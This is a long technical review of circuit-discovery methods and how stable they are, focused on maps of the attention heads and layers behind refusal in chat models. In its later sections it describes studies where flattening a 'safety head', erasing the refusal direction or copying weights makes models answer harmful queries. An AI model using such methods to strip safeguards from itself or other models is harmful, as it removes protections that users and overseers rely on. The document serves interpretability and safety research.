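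Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. But they list 30 agreement templates, and the circuits formed two main groups, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of templates. Their warning about interventions has stronger support. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to promote plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

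For refusal, the templates might be direct questions, role-play and requests for code. A researcher should make a separate map for each type before averaging the maps, and report the mix of types. A bootstrap that redraws prompts within each type keeps the mix fixed. The researcher can then change the mix to see which heads depend on it.

### Ratios with small denominators

Wu and colleagues also explain why the same circuit can score very well on one prompt and very badly on another. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which can be close to zero. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the full model's effect was small. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

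A single prompt can also have an outsized influence on a map of heads that uses the normalised patching effect. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5 on a prompt where the harmful and harmless versions differ by only 0.01. The effect on that prompt is 50, so among 100 prompts it adds 0.5 to the head's average, and a bootstrap redraw that includes the prompt twice adds 1. Dividing the average change by the average difference between the two versions avoids this.

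### Are heads more stable than edges?

Three studies repeated their analyses with new prompt seeds. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the heads that complete repeated segments in ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models trained on protein sequences. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) mapped how four language models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) linked features across layers of Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

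| Study | Reruns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pomerants and colleagues | 5 sets of 500 sequences | Heads in at least 4 of 5 runs: 149 of 180 (ESM-3), 102 of 124 (ESM-C) |
| Punzo and colleagues | 3 sets of 500 pairs | Edges: Jaccard 0.8–1.0 |
| Saadatinia and colleagues, toxicity | 2 draws | Features: 0.86; edges: 0.77 |
| Saadatinia and colleagues, sycophancy | 2 draws | Features: 0.62; edges: 0.58 |

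The 180 heads are those that appeared in at least one ESM-3 run. Since the average run selected 158, the counts imply an average Jaccard index of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Two random sets of 158 from the model's 1,152 heads would have an index of about 0.07. Neurons were much less stable in the same experiment, with only 36% of those that appeared in any ESM-3 run appearing in at least four. For ESM-C, the figure was 18%. Pomerants and colleagues attribute this partly to their rule of keeping a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer.

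Heads should be more stable than edges. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges. If a head acts through ten edges of nearly equal strength and the cutoff keeps only five, those five can change with every run while the head always stays in the circuit. In the feature circuits, edges were slightly less stable than the features they connect.

The protein result supports this expectation but doesn't settle what will happen with refusal. The models completed exact repeats with about 99% accuracy and inexact ones with about 79%, and the researchers kept only the sequences that the models completed correctly. The researchers also selected about 14% of ESM-3's heads. A top-ten list could be more or less stable than that selection, depending on how many heads score close to the list's cutoff.

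The high agreement in the animacy study shows that edges can be stable too. Like Méloux and colleagues, Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG, but they used a single sentence template and only pairs whose two versions the model clearly distinguished. Their circuits were also large, containing 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. When they asked for names instead of common nouns and searched again, the new circuits had an index of only about 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals.

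Even 0.8 to 1.0 may overstate the circuit's stability, because the researchers built their pairs by matching each noun in a group with every combination of that group's verbs. Different draws therefore share many of the same words, so the result is little evidence of how the circuit would change with new ones. Redrawing the nouns and verbs, instead of the finished pairs, would test that.

The feature study shows why two reruns are too few, since its two new draws agreed with each other more than with the original circuit. For toxicity, their edges had an index of 0.77 with each other but averaged 0.43 with the original. For sycophancy, the figures were 0.58 and 0.22. A researcher who compared only the two new runs would have overestimated how well the original circuit replicates.

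Saadatinia and colleagues also found that the vectors they built by averaging the selected features changed much less between draws than the lists of edges did, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. So a result that depends on a whole group of components can be reproducible even when the group's members vary between draws.

### New training seeds

In all three studies, "seed" means the draw of prompts. A new training seed, by contrast, produces a different model, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models that behave identically might therefore have top-ten lists with no head numbers in common.

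Researchers therefore have to compare roles. They can define a role by a test that doesn't mention head numbers, such as "attends from the last token to the correct name and raises that name's logit", and apply it to every head in both models. They can then compare how many heads fill the role, how deep in the network those heads are, and how much the behaviour changes without them.

Pomerants and colleagues did something similar for ESM-3 and ESM-C, whose heads cannot be matched by number because ESM-3 has 1,152 and ESM-C has 648. They measured several properties of each selected head, including how consistently it attends to a fixed distance and how strongly it attends between matching positions in the two repeats. They then grouped the ESM-3 heads by these properties and found 99 that attend to fixed distances, 43 that favour particular amino acids, and a small group that find the matching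 position and copy from it. They concluded that the two models use similar mechanisms, although only ESM-3 also relied on neurons sensitive to the protein's folded structure.

Matching each head to its most similar partner in another model can exaggerate agreement, because every head has a most similar partner even if the two are unrelated. Researchers should therefore pair heads on one set of prompts and measure their similarity on another. Searching for partners only within the same layer can understate agreement. Bali and colleagues searched this way, so they would have missed a match between a head in layer 9 of one model and a head with the same role in layer 10 of the other. This could explain some of the low similarity they found in the middle layers.

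Refusal circuits are easier to compare across seeds, because chat models usually learn much of their refusal behavior in training that starts from a finished base model. Two chat models trained from the same base with different seeds start with identical heads, so heads with the same number should still correspond unless the later training changed them drastically.

### Making a map more stable

Better scores can remove some of the noise. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), a variation on EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the altered prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there, the two scores are

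$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG weights every gradient equally, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation raised the output by 2, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG's score is 1, because it averages in the gradient from the second step, when the activation did not move.

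To compare CEAP with EAP-IG, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and made circuits for each template separately. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and they were about as faithful. CEAP also takes about as much compute to run, so there is little reason not to try it. But it can't remove the variation in the exact effects or merge the circuits of different templates. Like EAP-IG, it moves all the activations together, so it can't distinguish the two arrangements in the earlier two-head example.

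Sparse training was less successful. Wu and colleagues tested sparse models trained on computer code, because a model with few non-zero weights might have to use the same circuit for every template. The overlap between circuits for different templates rose with sparsity. But on one of the two coding tasks, the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been using the same parts for everything.

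Researchers can also rank heads by a cautious estimate, such as the average minus two standard errors. A head that averages 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10 would then score 0.10 and rank below a head that averages 0.25 with a standard error of 0.02, which would score 0.21. Méloux and colleagues suggest penalising variable scores in a similar way. This makes the list steadier, but it also lowers the rank of heads that act strongly on only one type of request, and those may be the heads the researcher wants to find.

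Voting keeps only the heads that several runs select. Suppose five runs use independent prompts and a head must appear in at least four. A head with a 90% chance of being selected in each run passes the vote 92% of the time, and one with a 50% chance passes 19% of the time. Voting removes many borderline heads, but the result still varies from one vote to the next for heads with a chance near 80%, which pass about 74% of the time.

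The four-out-of-five rule may also add little to a plain average. When Pomerants and colleagues used it, about 99% of the heads and MLPs it kept were also among those with the highest importance scores. Pooling all the prompts and ranking once would have given almost the same list, though without the selection frequencies.

Voting can drop both of two heads that do the same job, even though every run selects one of them. If their scores are so close that each run selects one or the other, each head appears in about half the runs, and a rule that requires a head to appear in four out of five runs will probably exclude both. A consensus list therefore needs its own intervention test on new prompts, because its combination of heads may not match the list from any single run.

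## Deciding whether two different maps describe different mechanisms

Two maps can share few heads and still describe the same mechanism. If two heads can do the same job, each run may select a different one. But overlap may also be low because the model computes its answer differently on the prompts used for each map, or because one map is mostly noise. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by overlap alone, so they have to test what the selected heads do.

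### How one task yields many circuits

The order of the search can affect which of two interchangeable parts ends up in a circuit. ACDC, a widely used method for finding circuits, works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time, and discards an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the order in which ACDC tests them is arbitrary. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied only this order on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

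| Replacement for removed activations | Average circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from the altered prompt | 353 edges | 174 | 608 |
| Zeros | 2,195 edges | 302 | 6,951 |

If either of two heads is enough for the task, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second can still perform the task alone. It then has to keep the second, so the order of testing determines which head ends up in the map. A map made by scoring each head separately doesn't depend on the order.

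Chen and colleagues also looked for different circuits on purpose. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Each circuit chose the right name over the wrong one on every prompt with all other edges set to zero, so two accurate circuits can have very few edges in common. Ordinary reruns overlap more, with a Jaccard index of 18.5% for two searches run without the penalty from different random starting points.

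A map of heads would hide most of this difference. When Chen and colleagues compared the same two circuits by components instead of edges, the Jaccard index was 64%. Each circuit used about 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would have an index of about 54%.

The paper also includes a proof that accurate circuits with little overlap can exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, some circuits must produce nearly the same outputs. GPT-2 small has 156 removable units in this proof, which gives at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. If each prompt's logit difference can take 100 distinguishable values, 23 prompts allow $10^{46}$ combinations, so the proof no longer guarantees that any two circuits match. The proof also depends on a separate assumption that the matching circuits agree with the full model. The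 experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the proof.

### Accurate circuits can use a different mechanism

When Chen and colleagues made 20 circuits with the overlap penalty, only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. But this test can miss a fairly stable core, because an edge with a 90% chance of selection in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 edges alone also produced the right name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that the circuits shared something important.

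Three of those edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They carry the input through the first MLP to the value vectors of head 10.7, and then to the output. This is odd, because Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit. The likely explanation is that the head attends equally to every position once its queries and keys receive no input. The wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and the right name once, so a head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would lower the wrong name's logit more.

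If so, the three-edge circuit gets the answer by counting names, which is different from how the published circuit works. High accuracy with everything else set to zero therefore doesn't show that a circuit describes what the intact model does.

Fewer circuits qualify under a stricter definition of success. Chen and colleagues compared two training goals for a method that learns which edges to keep. The lowest Jaccard index between any two indirect-object circuits was 0.06 when the circuit only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when it had to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Two refusal maps that both reproduce the refusal logit difference might likewise differ on the rest of the output.

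### Testing circuits under other conditions

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In their main task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must predict D. They kept this rule fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, three for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

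The circuits seemed to show that models process rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, with overlap indices of 0.385 and 0.366 in the largest model. The difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also had more edges.

The researchers then separated the edges found in all five conditions, the universal core, from those found in only one. They added the edges specific to one band to the core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the original band. It is near 1 if the edges help all bands about equally and near 0 if they help only the original band.

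| Model | Accuracy kept by universal core | Gain, same band | Gain, other bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 71% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 67% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 53% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 45% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 0.76 | 0.73 | 97% |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words, while the same number of random edges added at most 0.03. The edges specific to one frequency band gave 0% accuracy by themselves, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three reruns.

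The universal core became less adequate as models grew, mostly because requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core had lost. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

Transfer was imperfect in Pythia-1.4B, where rare-word circuits got 92% accuracy on common words but common-word circuits got only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, the common-word circuits lacked something needed for rare words. The choice of replacement activations also affected transfer. Efficiency ranged from 66% to 96% when the researchers used average activations instead of values from altered prompts.

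They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these figures are for each model's best layer, which was always at or near the end of the network. By then the stream largely contains the answer, so the swap would carry it over however the model had computed it. This is good evidence that the answers have the same format, but weaker evidence that the computations are the same.

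### Could the test have found a real difference?

To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only copying and disabling MLPs impaired only recall, so these six models used different parts for the two rules.

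In these six models, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the high transfer between frequency bands more convincing. However, copying with heads and recalling with MLPs are unusually distinct mechanisms, and two ways of refusing would probably share many more components.

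The paper also shows that a lenient test can hide differences. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of each component in the universal core, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the core's own edges. Tests of head maps are lenient in the same way because they normally keep or remove whole heads. This is reasonable for testing which heads matter, but it doesn't support claims about how those heads are connected.

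The results also do not establish that a model uses several independent routes at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports the claims that searches are unstable and that more than one circuit can be adequate, but that researchers would have to disable several circuits together to find out whether the model itself has separate routes.

### What a kappa of 0.015 shows

Mahale argues that circuits for the indirect-object task are not interchangeable if they were made differently. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, and 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median overlap among these circuits was 4%, but they are an uneven sample of the settings. Nearly all of the 3,960 combinations that used comprehensiveness (usually, how much performance falls without the selected part) succeeded, but only 877 of the 3,960 that used sufficiency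 (how much that part preserves by itself) did.

To see which settings mattered, Mahale compared the short statements he had derived from the circuits, which give their main layers and size.

| What both circuits have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Prompt seed | 73.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Of the chosen settings, the metric mattered most and the prompt seed made almost no difference. But pairs with the same seed still differed in their other settings, which caused so much variation that changing the seed added almost nothing to it. Two maps that differ only in their seed could therefore still disagree.

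The settings affect circuit size, and much of the disagreement depends on size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, he found different statements for 45% of pairs of ten-edge circuits and for none of the pairs with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. Calculating from his counts, about 87% of the pairs that still differed were pairs of ten-edge circuits. These circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly the same as guessing between the two names, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how the model does the task.

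Mahale's main evidence for different mechanisms is a kappa of 0.015 between the sets of prompts that two circuits get right. As with overlapping lists, kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but here the agreement expected by chance depends on the two circuits' accuracies.

Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and make their five errors on different prompts. They agree on 90% of prompts, but 90.5% agreement would be expected by chance given their accuracies, so kappa is −0.05. If one circuit is right on every prompt, its kappa with any imperfect circuit is zero. Kappa is also limited for the full model, which Wang and colleagues found chose the right name 99.3% of the time. Its kappa with a 95% accurate circuit could not exceed 0.24, even if the circuit repeated every error the model made.

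A kappa near zero shows that circuits don't tend to fail on the same prompts. Different mechanisms could cause this, but so could one mechanism with small random differences that change the answer on close calls. Circuits near chance accuracy can also have a low kappa because their correct answers are mostly luck. Mahale reports that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, while average accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. The low kappa could therefore come from luck in the smallest circuits, and from either different mechanisms or close calls in the largest.

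A rerun under the same conditions gives a fairer baseline. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Circuits from different frequency bands matched slightly more often than reruns from the same band, so changing the band added no disagreement. Mahale could make a similar comparison by calculating kappa for circuits that differ only in their prompt seed. Correlating the circuits' logit differences across prompts would be better, because it doesn't reduce each answer to right or wrong.

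The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the four larger models, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale's comparison includes many circuits that barely do the task, and those can't be interchangeable with circuits that do it well.

### Scoring each map on the other's prompts

Suppose a researcher makes one refusal map from direct questions and another from role-play prompts. Each map lists 20 heads. The maps share 14, so six heads in each don't appear in the other.

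The researcher should first check that each map works on new prompts of the type used to make it, for example by patching the outputs of the map's heads from harmful prompts into the paired harmless prompts. If this raises the refusal logit difference no more than patching random heads from the same layers does, the map may be noise, and there is no point in comparing its mechanism with the other map's.

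The same test on the other map's prompts shows how well the map transfers.

- If both maps work equally well on both types, the heads they don't share are probably interchangeable or unimportant.
- If each map works only on its own type, the model probably refuses the two types in different ways.
- If only one map transfers, it may include heads that the other needs but lacks, like the rare-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B.

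The lists should be the same length, or the longer one may transfer better because it has more heads. The researcher can then test the 14 shared heads alone and with the six heads unique to either map. If the shared heads do as well alone as either full map, the extra heads add little. If the shared heads work only with six more heads, but either group of six works on both types of prompt, the two groups are interchangeable. When there are several runs, the shared core should include heads that appear in most of them, because requiring heads to appear in every run can exclude some that matter.

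### Removing the shared heads and the remainders

The researcher should also remove the 14 shared heads, then each group of six, then both groups together, and measure the fall in the refusal logit difference each time. This table gives four possible results for the two groups of six.

| First six removed | Second six removed | Both removed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | Either group can do the job |
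| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Neither group matters much |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | The groups contribute separately |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | The job needs both groups |

The interaction is the fall from removing both groups minus the sum of the falls from removing each group alone. It is 1.3 in the first row, 0 in the next two, and −1.5 in the last. A positive value can also come from general damage, as with the random heads that Jiao and colleagues disabled, so the researcher should repeat the test with pairs of random groups from the same layers. Self-repair by heads outside both maps can still hide an effect.

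Chen and colleagues found that the three edges of their circuit interact strongly. When they removed any one edge from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it. Accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model tended to choose the wrong name. Other researchers should replicate the result before treating it as evidence of interchangeable parts.

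The effect of each removal should be measured separately on direct questions and role-play. If removing the shared heads stops the model from refusing direct questions but not role-play, those heads matter more for refusing direct questions, even though they are on both lists. Mixing prompt types can also make a core look more essential than it is. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full indirect-object task, but they could still find accurate circuits for each of its two sentence templates separately.

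### Swapping activations between prompt types

A head that appears on both maps may do different things in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues' finding that the same name mover head can carry different internal signals on different sentence templates.

To test this for refusal, the researcher can run a harmless role-play prompt and insert the shared heads' outputs from a harmful role-play prompt, then repeat this with outputs from a harmful direct question. If both sets of outputs raise the refusal logit difference by about the same amount, later layers probably use the signal the same way for both prompt types. If only the role-play outputs work, the shared heads probably carry signals specific to each type. Inserting activations from any different kind of prompt may disturb the model, so the researcher can use outputs from a harmless direct question as a control.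 The researcher should also report the heads in the last few layers separately, since their outputs may contain little more than the decision to refuse.

Swaps can also show whether two maps describe different stages of one mechanism. The researcher replaces the outputs of the six heads found only on the first map and checks whether this changes the outputs of the six heads found only on the second. If it does, the first group feeds the second. This test is especially useful for comparing a map made by direct logit attribution with one made by patching.

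These tests should also compare maps that the researcher expects to differ, such as a refusal map and a subject–verb agreement map from the same chat model. If the agreement heads transfer to refusal just as well as the heads from the second refusal map, the test is too lenient. With too few prompts, finding no difference between the refusal maps is weak evidence that they describe the same mechanism. Even with 75 circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues could reliably detect a same-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

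## Judging the published maps of refusal heads

Published studies place refusal in different parts of the model. One locates it in a single attention head, another in sets of 10 to 13 attention and MLP layers, and a third in MLP weights. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies scored different things, and only two of the five in the table rank individual heads.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Score | Unit | Test | Stability check |
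|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Three harmful benchmarks | Change in output or activations when a head is disabled | Head | Answers with top heads disabled | Other datasets, ablations and a second model |
| Siu and colleagues | Four chat models, 2 to 24 billion parameters | Six harmful benchmarks; Alpaca | Effect of erasing the refusal direction from an output | Attention or MLP layer | Answers to 512 test prompts | Full rerun, random tie-breaking, other thresholds |
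| Zong and colleagues | Two pairs, with and without safety training | Three harmful benchmarks; harmless controls | Refusals gained by copying weights | All attention weights, all MLP weights, MLP blocks | The copying itself | 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, for one pair |
| Weng and colleagues | 18 base and post-trained pairs | Matched pairs from JailbreakBench | Probe accuracy; push towards refusal words | Attention or MLP layer | Outputs swapped between paired prompts | Bootstrapped effects; other word lists |
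| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Reasoning models | AdvBench and UltraChat for the probe | Probe reading of a head's output | Head | Answers with low-scoring heads disabled | Probe tested on another benchmark |

### The Ships score and its single head

Zhou and colleagues named their divergence score Ships, for Safety Head ImPortant Score. For a harmful query $q$ and a head $h$, it is

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(q)\big),$$

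where $p_{-h}$ is the next-token distribution with the head disabled. They disabled heads in two ways. One flattens the head's attention, so that it attends equally to the current position and every earlier one. The other shrinks the head's output to almost nothing, which is zero ablation.

In the best-known result, flattening the attention of the highest-scoring head in Llama-2-7b-chat raised the share of harmful queries the model answered from 4% to 64%, averaged over three benchmarks. The researchers chose the head separately for each query, so the increase does not measure the effect of one particular head. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, the same procedure raised the share from 27% to 55%.

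To find heads that matter across queries, they extended the score to a whole dataset. They stack the last-layer activations for all the harmful queries into a matrix, with one row per query, and use singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in it. Each pattern has one number per query, which shows how strongly that query follows it. They then disable a head, find the patterns again, and add up the angles between the old and new sets:

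$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \arccos \sigma_r.$$

Here $R$ is the number of patterns kept, and $\sigma_r$ is the cosine of the $r$-th angle between the two sets. With two queries and one pattern, a change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) gives a cosine of 0.96 and a score of 0.28 radians.

Like the score for a single query, the dataset score has no sign. It can also miss a change in refusal. If disabling a head rotated every query's activation in the same way, the patterns across queries would stay the same and the head would score zero, even if the rotation moved every activation away from refusal.

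Sahara, a search procedure, uses this score to build groups of heads. It repeatedly adds the head that gives the highest score when disabled together with those already chosen, usually stopping at five or fewer. On the Malicious Instruct benchmark, disabling one head raised the share of queries that Llama-2-7b-chat answered by 63 percentage points, disabling three raised it by 72, and disabling five by 66. The researchers attribute the decline after three to nonsensical output, which they count as a failure to answer.

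They also flattened each of the model's 1,024 heads one at a time and judged the answers. Flattening most heads had a negligible effect, and flattening head 26 in layer 2 had the largest. A head this early has to act through many later components, so direct logit attribution would probably rank it low.

### How far the single-head result holds

The result depends heavily on how the head is disabled. When Zhou and colleagues selected and disabled heads by shrinking their outputs, disabling one to five heads raised the share of answered queries on Malicious Instruct by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The top-ten lists of heads from the two kinds of ablation hardly overlapped, even though the model and prompts were the same.

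According to the paper, these heads extract information about harm, and flattening their attention prevents this. But a head with flattened attention still produces output, and that unusual output could itself disrupt refusal in later layers. Shrinking the output of head 26 and judging the answers would help distinguish these explanations. Scores on five general tasks fell only slightly after the researchers disabled safety heads, which is evidence against broad damage but does not rule out a disturbance that mainly affects refusal. The two ablations also do not always differ much in effect. On Malicious Instruct, they raised Vicuna's share by similar amounts, 11 and 13 points on average.

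The input format also matters. The main experiments used a plain layout with "Query" and "Answer" headings instead of Llama's own chat template. With the official template and a system prompt, the unmodified model answered no harmful queries, and flattening the safety head's attention raised the share to over 30%. The effect persists under these more normal conditions but is smaller. An answer counted as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals and passed filters for short and repetitive text, so evasive or incoherent answers could still count.

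Zhou and colleagues also report that the top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna overlap substantially. Both models come from Llama-2-7b, so their head numbers correspond. When they put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model, it remained almost as safe as before. This suggests that refusal relies on heads that were already useful before safety training. But two models from one base are a small sample, and the overlap may include heads that affect almost any output.

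Later work gives less support to the idea of a single decisive component. Siu and colleagues erased the refusal direction from the outputs of many layers at once and found that exempting any one layer barely changed the result. They studied whole layers in other models and used a different intervention, so this doesn't refute the finding about head 26. *From Detection to Refusal* identifies separate detection and refusal heads, which also suggests that a single "safety head" is too simple an account. The 2024 result is best treated as early evidence that a few heads can strongly affect refusal in one model under one kind of ablation.

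### Layers that build the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues looked for a small set of layers from which erasing the refusal direction is enough to stop the model refusing. They started with every component before the layer where they had found the direction. In a quick first stage, they discarded components that hardly affected the activations' projection onto it. They then repeatedly exempted from erasure the component whose exemption least reduced the effect on the model's answers, and stopped when the next exemption would have reduced it by more than five percentage points.

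| Model | Components selected | Attention layers / MLPs | Effect kept | Mean Jaccard, random tie-breaking | In all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 5 / 8 | 88% | 0.88 | 12 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 2 / 9 | 97% | 0.66 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 4 / 7 | 91% | 0.71 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 2 / 8 | 101% | 0.81 | 8 |

The selected sets contain 28% to 48% of the components, and erasing the direction from them produces 88% to 101% of the effect of erasing it once from the residual stream. To check the selection, the researchers erased the direction only from the components they had left out. This produced less than 4% of the full effect in Gemma and Phi, but 18% in Mistral and 35% in Qwen. In Mistral and Qwen, the selected components are sufficient for most of the effect, but the direction also matters in others.

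Erasing the direction from only the selected sets also did less general damage than erasing it from every earlier component. In Phi-4-Mini, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2 points instead of 22, although the selected-set version also changed only about half of the coordinates.

The paper describes attention as the dominant source of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts because attention layers make the largest single contributions to the refusal direction in all four models. MLPs, which make up 32 of the 45 selected components, could still contribute more in total. The selected sets account for only 50% to 63% of the direction, so they leave out many small contributions.

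### How stable those layers are

In the second stage, Siu and colleagues treated two exemptions as tied if their effects on the success rate differed by 0.005 or less, which is about two of the 463 validation prompts. By that rule, 55% to 73% of the steps involved a tie. They reran the stage three times with random tie-breaking, and between 8 and 12 components appeared in all three reruns and the original run.

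Random sets of the same sizes would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.2 to 0.3, so chance alone doesn't explain the agreement. Only Gemma and Mistral pass the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest for bootstrapped circuits. These runs all used the same prompts, and new validation prompts would add variation, especially when two prompts are enough to separate a tie from a clear choice.

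The researchers also repeated both stages from scratch with the same settings. The sets for Phi and Mistral did not change. In Gemma, attention layer 5 replaced attention layer 10, and in Qwen, attention layer 11 and the MLP in layer 11 replaced attention layer 12. Both changes involved an attention layer, so one run is not enough to decide which layers to search for refusal heads.

The sets are more sensitive to the first-stage threshold than the paper suggests. In its table, the share of harmful prompts answered falls at the loosest setting from 92% to 74% in Phi, from 89% to 69% in Qwen and from 86% to 73% in Mistral. The share stays within roughly five points of the main result at the other settings, but the paper states that it does so at every setting.

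### Why copied MLP weights restore more refusal

Zong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about attention. They copied either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights from each safety-trained model into its counterpart. In the pair based on Qwen, the MLP weights produced 27 refusals out of 30 on AdvBench and the attention weights produced 10. This ratio of MLP to attention refusals, 2.7, was the smallest across both model pairs and three benchmarks. In the larger check on the same pair, the MLP weights produced 61 refusals out of 100 and the attention weights produced 8. The MLP weights also led to more refusals of harmless prompts, 33 out of 100 compared with 2 for the attention weights.

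The comparison is uneven because MLPs contain far more weights than attention does. Based on the published dimensions of the Qwen-based model, the MLPs in four layers have about as many weights as all its attention layers together. Copying a single four-layer block of MLP weights gave between 4 and 13 refusals out of 100, while copying all the attention weights gave 8. So the difference is small for equal numbers of weights, and MLPs have a large advantage only when the researchers copy many blocks together.

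In the second pair, the safety-trained model started from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B. If the counterpart is the plain base model, as its name suggests, the copied weights include the effects of general instruction training as well as safety training.

The block of MLPs in layers 8 to 11 was the most consistent location in the study. It came first in all six searches over models and benchmarks, but never beat the next block by more than one refusal out of 30. In two searches it tied with other blocks on refusals, once because no single block produced any, and came first on a tie-breaking rule that counts other safe answers. The agreement across six searches is better evidence than any of these margins, and the same block led again in the larger check, by 13 refusals to 11.

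Copying weights measures what safety training changed, whereas the refusal direction measures how activations differ between prompts. A head can supply a large part of that difference with weights that safety training hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues found that restoring the base model's attention weights barely reduced safety, as one would expect in that case. Their result and the weight-copying result therefore support each other, even though one paper emphasises attention heads and the other MLPs.

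### Recognising harm and writing refusal

Weng and colleagues propose an account that could fit both sides, in which attention makes harm recognisable and MLPs turn that information into refusal. In all 36 models they tested, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than MLP outputs, with the largest gap in early layers. In all 18 post-trained models, MLPs pushed harder than attention towards refusal words on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, and the push that post-training had strengthened was the one from the MLPs.

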